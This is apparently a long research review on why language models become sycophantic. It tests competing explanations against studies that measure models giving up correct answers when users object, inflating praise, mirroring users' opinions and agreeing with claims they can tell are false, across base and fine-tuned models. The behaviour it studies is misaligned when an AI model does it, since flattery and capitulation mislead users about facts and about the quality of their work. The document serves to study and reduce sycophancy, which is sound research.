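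The models can treat wishes and reasons differently, though. When the researchers instructed Llama to check users' claims before agreeing, the rate at which it yielded to wishes dropped from 58% to 4%, but the rate at which it yielded to users who gave a reason for the wrong answer dropped only from 90% to 79%. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad didn't report testing wishes on the frontier models. Such a test would be useful because a model whose only fault was overrating evidence should ignore wishes.

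The formula has another problem once a conversation is under way. It predicts that a claim of fixed weight will overturn loosely held answers much more often than firm ones. But Yao and colleagues found that most of their finished assistants gave up firm answers nearly as readily as loose ones when a user objected and named an alternative. The researchers call this compliance rather than updating.

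"Are you sure?" on its own is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If users object to wrong answers twice as often as to right ones, an objection should have a weight of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is too little to overcome China's lead of 2.89. Current models still sometimes give in to unsupported objections. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that a correct solution to an engineering problem is wrong. Commercial models rejected the correct solution in 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves, with rates ranging from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

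An objection can help even without evidence, by prompting the model to check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told small open models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on general-knowledge questions:

| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
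|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Lee also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, which wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. With long replies, it did not improve on predictions made from the model's confidence alone. Caving and self-correction therefore looked like one tendency only when replies were too short for the model to reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's behavioral tests all asked for the option letter alone, so the link they found between sycophancy and useful updating may be weaker in models that work through a problem first, although Lee tested only bare objections.

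Too much trust in the prompt does not seem to explain praise at all. After the 1,000 parameters were removed, Llama's feedback on users' mathematics, arguments and poems was positive about as often as before (49.9%, against 49.4% before), and Qwen's was positive slightly more often. A measure of validating and indirect advice fell by less than two points in both models. Even in factual conversations, a model can concede to the user without changing its answer. When Lee's OLMo-2 model wrote long replies, it opened about 80% of them by conceding to the user but gave up only 20% of its right answers. Giving too much weight to the user's claim could explain the abandoned answers, but not the concessions that came with answers the model kept.

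## Which forms of sycophancy each account predicts, and how strongly

All the accounts predict that a model will sometimes agree with a mistaken user, so more examples of this don't favor one account over another. Their predictions differ more for other forms of sycophancy. The strengths in the table are rough rankings inferred from each mechanism, not measured rates. Amplification and proxy failure share a row because both increase whatever the reward overvalues.

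| Account | Deferring to a false claim | Giving up a right answer | Mirroring opinions | Inflating praise | Accepting a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-matching raters | Strong for popular errors, reversed for rare ones | Weak: a bare objection states no belief to match | None with independent raters, strong if authors rate | None with independent raters, moderate if authors rate their own work | Strong for popular premises: raters believe them too |
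| Partial observability | Strong where raters trust users and can't check | Moderate: an objection hints at an error | None: no hidden fact to miss | Weak: raters may miss flaws, but nothing favors praise | Strong: a fluent answer hides the bad premise |
| Amplification and proxy failure | Depends on the reward gap; weak if the model knows the answer | Depends on the gap; stronger if the model already wavers | Can be strong: the model has no settled answer | Can be strong: praise can always be more extravagant | Depends on the gap; stronger if the model often misses the error |
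| Persona | Moderate: contradiction is unpleasant, but facts restrain | Strong: giving in ends the disagreement | Strong: shared views win favor | Strong: flattery is part of the role | Moderate: correcting people is awkward |
| Trust in the prompt | Strong: the claim counts as evidence | Strong if the user names an alternative, weak for bare doubt | Weak: a biography is poor evidence | None, unless the user vouches for the work | Strong: the premise counts as information |

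The accounts differ most in whether they predict unearned praise. An assistant trained into a people-pleasing character would flatter users routinely, but if training only made it overrate claims in its prompt, we would not expect it to call a dull poem brilliant. The accounts differ almost as much on whether the assistant will mirror users' opinions. If independent raters voted for their own opinions, training would teach the assistant to give every user the raters' majority view instead of matching each user's own.

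The predictions in the amplification row depend on how often the starting model already agrees with users. Suppose agreement earns 0.5 more reward than disagreement for every form of sycophancy. At optimization strength 1, a model that sided with users on 50% of political questions would then do so on 62%, while a model that accepted 5% of false claims would accept only 8%. The same reward bias therefore produces much more mirroring of political views than deference on facts.

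Several accounts can be true at once, because raters' errors can create the reward gap that optimization enlarges. The persona and trust accounts do not require such a gap.

### Firm answers and checkable topics

If a model gives users' claims too much weight, sycophancy should fall steadily as the model becomes more confident in its answer, because a claim has to outweigh that confidence. Amplification predicts something similar under weak optimization, which barely changes an answer the model almost always gives. On the persona account, confidence should matter less, because a people-pleaser agrees despite knowing better. The two accounts based on raters' beliefs and limited view make no prediction here, because they concern what raters know, not how sure the model is.

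*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared models' accuracy in six languages with how often they dropped right answers. The correlations were consistently positive, so models tended to drop right answers more often in the languages where they were more accurate. If knowledge protected a model, the reverse should have happened. For Qwen on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, the rank correlation was 0.88. Each correlation rests on only six languages, and a model also gets harder questions right in its best languages, perhaps with less confidence, which could make it drop those answers more easily. The result still fits poorly with the trust account, as does Yao and colleagues' finding that most assistants gave up firm answers nearly as readily as less firm ones.

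Partial observability most clearly predicts that sycophancy will be rare on topics where raters can check answers and common on topics where they can't. If raters instead favor answers that match their beliefs, the same pattern would appear only if checking changed their minds. Amplification adds no prediction of its own. A model that has become a people-pleaser should be about equally sycophantic on every topic. The trust account predicts nothing about checking by raters, but models often know checkable subjects well, so they could produce the same pattern by holding to their answers more firmly on those subjects.

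Inflated praise is less common in subjects where answers can be checked. *Sycophantic Praise* counts praise as excessive when it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 0.3% of replies about chemistry, 1.3% about economics and 41.9% about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 overpraised users in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning. In the checkable subjects, it praised users in more than half of its replies, but seldom excessively.

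Raters can check a chemistry answer against an answer key, but they have no equivalent for a moral argument. That difficulty alone doesn't explain flattery, because it would let unfair criticism through just as easily. Something else must favor praise, such as raters who prefer supportive feedback or a flattering character the model has learned, and easy checking restrains that effect.

### Who rates, and how hard training pushes

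Belief matching should have the largest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. On the misconception that only 5% of people held, labels from prompt authors favored agreement, while labels from independent raters favored correction. Partial observability predicts a less certain change, because an author probably trusts her own claim more than a stranger would but also knows details of her situation that help her recognize bad advice. Amplification passes on any difference that reaches the reward. The persona and trust accounts predict nothing directly, though author labels could change which character or habit is rewarded most.

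*From Preference Data to Personalization* offers some suggestive evidence by comparing three sets of human preferences. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose responses as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment uses annotators from five countries to study diverse values. The margin below is how much more often, in percentage points, people preferred the more validating response than the less validating one.

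| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Arena users favored responses that validated invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, but the two groups hardly differed on valid facts. People defending their own conduct could produce this pattern. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

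The amplification account predicts that greater optimization pressure will increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others. Proxy failure also predicts an eventual decline in overall quality. Belief matching and partial observability explain why certain responses earn more reward, but they don't predict how far training will push the model toward those responses. The trust account predicts that more pressure will matter only if following users' claims earns a reward.

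The persona account differs in predicting a limit on how often a model will agree with mistaken users. In the example with two characters, the people-pleaser agreed with 70% of mistaken users, so if training could change only the mixture of the two, it could not raise agreement above 70%, however strong the pressure. Reweighting individual responses has no such limit, and with author labels it raised agreement to 99%.

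### Model size, the source of the claim and spread between forms

No account makes a firm prediction about model size. A larger assistant has learned more facts, which should help it resist false claims, but it may also be better at using information in the prompt. A larger reward model predicts raters' preferences more accurately, but those preferences include their biases. A larger base model can simulate both flatterers and candid experts more convincingly. The earlier studies that Yao and colleagues review also conflict. One found that larger models were more sycophantic, while another, covering 17 models, found that larger models were better at resisting sycophancy.

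Varying who makes a claim is a better test of these accounts. If sycophancy is misplaced trust, a user and an equally reliable friend should have equal influence on the model's answer. If it is people-pleasing, the user should have more. Independent raters who follow their own beliefs would reward the same answer whoever made the claim, while raters who made the claim themselves would reward agreement with it. The amplification account makes no prediction of its own.

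Partial observability is harder to distinguish from trust. A rater who can't check an answer will reasonably prefer deference to a professor over deference to an ordinary user. Training on her labels would then give the model the same ranking of sources that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found. The similar ranking in base models supports their account more strongly, because those models weren't trained on raters' labels.

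Some of the evidence on sources that Yao and colleagues cite counts against their view. In that research, a simple statement of opinion reliably made models sycophantic, but the user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference. If the model is judging evidence, a claim of expertise should add some weight, although anyone can make one.

The most direct test of the persona account is to train a model on one form of sycophancy and check whether others appear. If a model learns to flatter bad poems because it has become a people-pleaser, it should also start giving up correct answers when users object. The trust account predicts that a model trained to accept any one of false claims, false premises or objections that name an alternative will start accepting the other two. It also predicts spread to claims from third parties, but not to praise. In their simplest forms, the other accounts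 predict nothing about spread, though shared parameters could cause some.

### Is there one thing to explain?

A model's score on one sycophancy test can reveal little about its score on another, which would be unusual if sycophancy were a single trait. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which challenges models' factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and evasion in personal advice. The two tests may not have used the same version of Gemini or compared it with the same other models.

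The research also covers some forms of sycophancy much more than others. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual errors, and only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. An explanation could therefore fit most of the literature without explaining praise.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference inside models. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise such as "You are fantastic." This let them compare sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement with a correct claim, and praise. They found a direction in the models' internal activity for each behavior, using the same basic method that produced the persona vectors.

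In Qwen3-30B's early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to 0.07, meaning they were nearly perpendicular. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout the network.

The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity while it answered. Averaged across layers, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and changed no other behavior by more than 1.0. Steering toward praise changed praise by 9.3 points and changed no kind of agreement by more than 0.4. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering toward praise changed praise by 38.8 points but also one kind of agreement by 7.9.

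Qwen3-30B was also tested on harder questions about common misconceptions, where it agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering. Steering along sycophantic agreement still affected sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it affected genuine agreement. In longer conversations without fixed templates, steering made the model give in slightly earlier and left praise unchanged.

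The praise in the main experiment was compliments added to replies, so real flattery may be less separate from agreement. Sycophantic agreement always involved a false statement, so its direction may partly represent falsehood. The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement does not contradict Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's evidence that deference and useful updating share parameters, because agreeing with a claim the model can already identify as true requires no updating.

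Even giving in to objections may not be one behavior. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with abandoning a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They trained a classifier on internal activity from the factual conversations, then tested it on the opinion conversations. It scored 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The steering directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Two models can therefore show the same forms of sycophancy but represent them differently.

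Jain and colleagues also measured how compactly Gemma 2 9B represented its three styles of people-pleasing. Adding the eight main directions for approval-seeking to runs with a neutral prompt reproduced 98% of the change in behavior that the approval-seeking prompt caused. The figure was 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance.

The styles also shared many of the model's internal components. Jain and colleagues examined 96 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling 26 of them disrupted warmth more than the other styles, but no head was selectively important for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. This further supports one general people-pleasing tendency with variations, rather than three independent mechanisms. The styles came from deliberately designed prompts and situations in one model, so ordinary training may not produce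 the same ones.

Instructions against sycophancy also affect some forms more than others. The table shows how three measures changed when Shapira, Cheng and Orgad instructed their two open models to check users' claims before agreeing. The feedback row shows how often comments on users' mathematics, arguments and poems were positive, and the advice row shows the average rate of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

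| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding on factual questions | 57% → 22% | 51% → 48% |
| Positive feedback on users' work | 49% → 25% | 42% → 29% |
| Validating or indirect advice | 92% → 96% | 98% → 99% |

Llama yielded less on factual questions and gave less positive feedback, as expected if both had a single cause, but its advice did not improve. Qwen's feedback also became less positive, but its yielding on factual questions hardly changed. Some positive feedback is deserved, so less of it doesn't always mean less sycophancy.

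All this counts against a single mechanism that operates whenever a model is sycophantic, but it doesn't rule out a single cause in training. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, though a treatment for one may do nothing for the other. Rewarding models for pleasing users could similarly strengthen separate mechanisms for agreement and praise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives a small example of one cause with several effects. Prompting models to be highly sycophantic raised all three facets of its measure of how people perceive sycophancy.

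Successfully steering a model with a single "sycophancy" direction doesn't show that there is just one mechanism either. If the directions for agreement and praise are at right angles and equal in length, the direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so pushing along it will increase both. Vennemeyer and colleagues say this kind of overlap is why earlier researchers could steer sycophancy without distinguishing its forms.

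Researchers would have to change training and measure each form of sycophancy to find out whether the forms share a cause. If removing rewards for agreement reduced praise, mirroring and factual deference, they would probably share a cause, even if the finished model produced them through separate mechanisms. If only factual deference fell, the other forms would need another explanation.

### Three disputed questions

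The accounts disagree about when sycophancy appears. If training for human approval creates it, there should be little before preference training. On the trust account, a base model may already defer to claims, while on the persona account it can simulate a flatterer without that being its usual character. The timing may also differ by form of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that yielding to rebuttals fell in all three of their models between the base model and the end of SFT, while mirroring and validating advice increased.

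Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy arises only when preference labels reward agreeing with users who are wrong. If it comes from raters' beliefs or limited view, the labels must reward such agreement, so correcting them should remove the sycophancy. Proxy failure, a change of persona or too much trust could produce sycophancy even from accurate labels. Training a model on labels that never favor wrong agreement would test this.

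The last dispute is whether the trained model pursues approval. None of the accounts requires this, although the account on which the model learns a people-pleasing character comes close. A model that pursued approval should stop agreeing if it learned that its grader preferred corrections, whereas a model that agreed out of habit, or because it trusted the user's claim too much, would have no such reason to change its answer.

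## Does sycophancy appear before approval training?

Researchers have tested base models for sycophancy since 2022 and reached opposite conclusions. They measured different forms of sycophancy, and because a base model hasn't been trained to hold a conversation, its answers can depend on how the question is formatted.

### The early results

The dispute began with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), which used short biographies to test whether a model mirrors a user's views. It tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger models agreed with the user more often. Yao and colleagues recount that large models already did this after pretraining, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. Perez's team thought it might come from internet discussions, where people often talk to others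 who share their views.

The result didn't hold for OpenAI's base models when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tested them in 2023 on the questions about language-processing research. The models agreed with the user roughly 53 to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%, and larger models didn't agree more often than smaller ones. Only some of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly tended to agree with users.

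One suggestion was that Anthropic's "zero-step" models weren't true base models. In other work, the company had trained models to behave as if they had always just read the prompt with fourteen assistant conversations, and such a model would already have learned to act like the assistant. Perez replied that his team hadn't used that step. Using a prompt closer to Anthropic's changed the OpenAI results only slightly. A difference in training text may explain the gap, but nobody has shown that it does.

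Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on Google's PaLM in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the base model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. When the researchers removed the user's opinions from the prompts, the models no longer favored the answers that matched them. Larger models may simply be better at working out which answer fits the user's biography.

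Instruction tuning had a larger effect. At the smallest model size, Flan-PaLM, which Google fine-tuned to follow instructions, repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than the base model. The paper describes no preference training for Flan-PaLM, so training on examples alone seems to have been enough to cause the increase. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples never taught the model to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. This explanation is close to the trust account, except that the model treats the opinion as an instruction rather than as a true statement.

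Flan-PaLM also agreed with claims it could recognize as false. All but the smallest model rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time. But when the user claimed to agree with the sum, the models tended to agree too. Neither a rater's mistaken belief nor a gap in the model's knowledge can explain this.

Further fine-tuning then reduced the sycophancy. Wei and colleagues built examples in which a user's agreement or disagreement with a statement was unrelated to whether it was true, and the correct reply depended only on the statement. After this training, the models followed the user 4.7 to 10.0% less often on questions of opinion. On the sums, the larger models became almost perfect, but the smallest began to agree with every wrong one. The researchers had to leave out statements that a model couldn't already judge, because it might learn only to answer at random from them.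 Supervised examples can therefore both teach and weaken sycophancy without preference labels.

### Three open models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy throughout the training of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The table gives the models' scores in percent, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
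| Giving up right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validating or indirect advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
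| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% means less for opinions, where a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. Counting only agreement above that baseline, Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later excess after SFT. In all three families, the base models had about half of the finished models' excess, well above what OpenAI's old base models showed. In OLMo 3, the largest rise came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference labels alone don't easily explain rises both before and after the stage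 that uses them.

The first test is harder to interpret because it combines two forms of sycophancy. Yang's team had GPT-5.5 write rebuttals that named a wrong answer. Half came after the tested model's answer, and half came before the question, as a note saying what the answer was. The second half measures deference to a claim in the prompt, so a base model could score high without ever changing its answer when simply asked "Are you sure?"

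Comparing only the base and SFT models can also hide a rise in between. SmolLM3's score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during an intermediate stage of training on reasoning, and then SFT more than doubled it to 53.4%.

The advice test distinguishes two other forms of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's framing of the problem. Base models received a plain question-and-answer prompt, and the researchers discarded 52 to 85% of their replies as incoherent or off the point. In the remaining replies to open questions, the base models validated the user's feelings 37 to 47% of the time, and SFT raised this to 65 to 84%. But the base models already accepted the user's framing in more than 90% of those replies. People answering the same questions validated the user 19% of the time and accepted the framing 63% of the time. Models seem to learn to validate feelings mostly from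 example conversations, but they accept the user's framing even without assistant training.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a source in the training data by measuring how strongly each dataset activated a sycophancy direction inside the finished models. Preference data scored higher per example than SFT data in only one of the three families, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The top-scoring datasets were all SFT data and tended to feature invented people and cheerful words like "glad," which loosely fits the persona account. However, the number of examples is a poor measure of influence, because preference training uses the difference between two responses, and a few pairs may change a model more than many ordinary examples.

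### Firm answers and strong claims

Counting changed answers can also be misleading about how training affects sycophancy. Suppose a base model's right answer leads a wrong one by 1 in log-odds, and a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the wrong answer, so the model switches. After training, the lead is 5 and the same claim shifts the log-odds by 3, so the model keeps its answer. The trained model would be counted as less sycophantic, even though the claim moved it twice as far.

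Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They separately measured how far a model's preferred answer led the other options and how much a user's suggestion shifted the probabilities. To do this, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and recorded how the probability of each option changed. Training after the base stage made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on most of the question sets rose by only a few points. The trained models therefore changed fewer answers than their base models, even though the suggestion shifted their probabilities at least as much.

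Every base model already ranked sources much as the models trained from it did. The researchers picked ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked them across five lineages and four sets of questions. Base and trained models agreed on which source ranked higher in 196 of 200 cases. This consistency supports the trust account because the ranking was present before any training on human ratings.

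The base models distinguished only crudely between reliable and unreliable sources, though. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B," had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about as much influence as a mention, and a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds. The user's "I insist the answer is B" had the largest effect, although it is hardly better evidence than a professor's opinion. Later training increased the influence of professors and users several-fold in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in Llama 3.1. Approval training could have contributed to that increase without being the origin of deference.

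*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found the same division in 56 versions of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning mainly increased the right answer's lead. Small tuned models could be easier to sway into changing their answers than their base models, but large tuned models were usually harder to sway. Studies of small and large models could therefore disagree about whether assistant training causes factual sycophancy, even if both measured it correctly.

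One result that still doesn't fit comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested base and finished models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, wrong worked examples and a fake earlier reply. In four families, the base model switched only 0.2 to 4% as many answers as the finished model. For Llama 3.1, the base model switched 11 answers and the finished model switched about 5,950.

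The conflict is sharper because base models' answers are less firm, so these models should switch more often, as they did in Yao's tests. The two studies also tested four of the same base models. Part of the gap may come from comparing counts instead of rates, since a base model that got fewer questions right without the cue had fewer correct answers it could change. The other study's prompts also came from a benchmark written for assistants. Yao's team found that a chat format made little difference, but its prompts were much simpler.

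Gupta and colleagues also examined the base models' internals and found that the user's suggestion was easier to detect there than any other cue they compared. So the models may have represented the suggestion in Gupta's setup without acting on it. Testing Yao's sentences and Gupta's prompts on the same questions, and reporting rates for both, would probably resolve this.

### Giving in during a conversation

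By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that base models gave up fewer right answers than finished models when the user objected after the model had answered. They replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," and sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly the model had held its answer. The three base models they could test gave up at most 20% of their right answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the most firmly held fifth. The finished models gave up more than half in the least firmly held fifth and 6 to 52% in the most firmly held.

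Sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tülu 3 gave in to users most often after SFT, and direct preference optimization (DPO) made it more resistant, so a reward for agreement can't have started the sycophancy in that model. In OLMo 2, giving in became more common at every stage, so approval training may have amplified it. Approval training may also have amplified it in OLMo 3, where Blank and colleagues saw the rate rise from 12% to 32% during DPO.

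The models switched answers much more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B," the trained models switched 61 to 100% of their correct answers. The same sentence placed before the question had changed only 12 to 52%. Most of the models switched even the answers they held most firmly. OLMo 2 switched all of its firmest answers after SFT and at each later stage, and the finished Llama 3.1 and Mistral models switched nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 was the exception. It switched most of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

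Trust in the user can explain this result only if the user's word outweighs almost any preference the model has for its original answer, and a model that behaves like that isn't weighing evidence in any useful sense. People-pleasing, or conceding to end a disagreement, explains the result better. But Llama 3.1's base model also gave up about half its answers, however firmly it held them, so assistant training can't be the only source of this indifference to confidence.

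Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked how models give in to users over a much longer period, using 741 saved copies of models from 30 lineages. In one question, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict and ran each question with both possible verdicts. The user then stated an opinion, objected or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

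The neutral remark serves as a baseline because models early in training reverse their verdicts even without a reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 did so 46% of the time after the neutral remark. By the end of pretraining, a reversal was 54 percentage points more likely after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. The model was also 84 points more likely to say "wrong" when the user said "wrong" than when the user said "acceptable."

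Most of the lineages gave way before any assistant training, but the onset varied:

| Model | When yielding to an opposing opinion became substantial | Increase in reversals beyond the neutral remark |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Already present in the earliest public copy | No lasting trend over 53 copies |
| OLMo 3 7B | When its developers added instruction data late in pretraining | 24 → 59 points within 2,000 steps |
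| Apertus 8B | At SFT | 10 → 27 points |

Yielding typically changed by only 11 points between the base model and the finished one, and it could rise or fall. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that yielding originates in preference training.

Huang and Cai also saw base models give in to bare objections, which seems to contradict Yao's finding that base models resist them. The number of options probably explains much of the difference. When there are only two possible verdicts, doubting one suggests the other, so "Are you sure?" works like naming an alternative. Yao and colleagues found an exception to their own result on a set of two-option questions. Huang and Cai also challenged verdicts that someone else had written for the models, which the models may never have favored.

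### Which questions a model gives way on

Two models can give in to pressure equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai measured how strongly pressure affected a model's answers to each of 240 questions, then tested whether the pattern in an earlier copy of the model predicted the pattern in the finished one. They first controlled for the earlier copy's answers without pressure, so that the prediction wouldn't simply reflect questions on which it wavered anyway.

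The base models typically removed only about 3% of the remaining error in predicting how the finished models would respond to an opposing opinion. SFT set part of the final pattern, and DPO usually set most of it. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the copy saved after DPO removed 85% of the remaining error, while the best of the other assistants built on the same base model removed 19%. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant came from the same Llama base, but in the peanut story an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

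Amplification predicts roughly this pattern. A reward that favors agreement on some prompts and correction on others should change which prompts a model gives in to the user on, though the average rate may hardly change. The evidence is indirect, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no reward, also produced part of the pattern, and nobody has checked whether these models give in on the questions where their own training favored agreement.

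The simplest persona account does worse, because a change of character should increase yielding on all questions rather than change which questions produce it. Trust in the prompt explains part of the pattern, since answers without pressure accounted for about 71% of the variation between moral questions and 45% between factual ones, but it doesn't explain why training changed the rest of the pattern.

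Developers can also use this finding to predict where a finished model will give in, by testing the version from just before the last training stage. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, 90% of the questions that were most sensitive after DPO were also among the most sensitive in the finished model. With a different assistant built from the same base model, the overlap was 50%.

### Approval at second hand

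Sycophancy that appears before a model's own preference training may still come from human approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data for their three open models, and those frontier models had themselves gone through preference training. A model trained on conversations from an assistant that learned to please raters can pick up the same habit without seeing any preference labels. The paper would then be right that sycophancy appears before the model's own preference training, but its title would be wrong to rule out preferences as the cause.

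Approval may even reach base models through their pretraining data. Qwen2.5 was the exception in Gupta's study, because its base model followed misleading cues about 50% more often than the finished one. Its developers had used earlier finished Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, though their comparison can't test it. OLMo 3's jump during pretraining also coincided with the addition of instruction data. But Apertus had instruction-style text in its pretraining data too, and it stayed fairly resistant until SFT.

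Chatbot text in the pretraining data can't explain all of the sycophancy in base models. PaLM dates from early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its pretraining text can have included very little from approval-trained chatbots, yet its larger base models still mirrored users' opinions. People who write online often agree with whoever they are talking to, and a model that predicts their text well will sometimes do the same.

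None of these studies measured inflated praise of a user's work. The early sycophancy direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found doesn't show that models gave such praise, because a model can represent a flatterer without flattering users. If inflated praise were rare until preference training, training for approval would remain the best explanation for it, regardless of when models began deferring to users on facts.

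### An experiment that would settle it

Comparing published models can't separate the causes, because the data, training method and training stage all change at once. To separate them, a developer would have to start from one base model whose pretraining text contained no chatbot output. One copy would go through SFT on replies written by people, and another on replies to the same prompts written by an approval-trained assistant. Two copies of each resulting model would then go through preference training, one with ordinary human labels and the other with the winner of each pair chosen at random.

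The tests should cover all five forms of sycophancy at every stage. For factual questions, they should use at least four options, give every version the same wording and compare answers given with equal confidence. For opinions, they should include users on both sides to measure how often agreement occurs by chance. Several training runs of each kind would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

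If the copy trained on human-written replies and randomly assigned labels still gave up firm answers when users objected, approval wouldn't be necessary for capitulation. If that copy kept its answers but the copy trained on the assistant's replies gave its answers up right after SFT, approval would be the likely source, even though the model had not yet been trained on preference labels. If both copies kept their answers until they were trained on ordinary labels, the usual explanation would be right about both the cause and the stage.

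## Do preference labels reward wrong agreement, and must they?

The usual explanation of sycophancy assumes that the people who label preference data choose responses that agree with mistaken users. Researchers can check this in the data itself, regardless of how a model behaved before preference training. But much of the agreement in such data is with users who are right, which makes this harder to check.

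### The evidence from 2023

Sharma and colleagues started with labels that already existed. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices from those comparisons:

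$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters to raters. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

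This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks. The regression adds up the features, so it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. That weight could be positive even if raters rewarded agreement only when the user was right. The feature also covered the user's preferences, and giving a short answer to a user who wants one isn't sycophantic.

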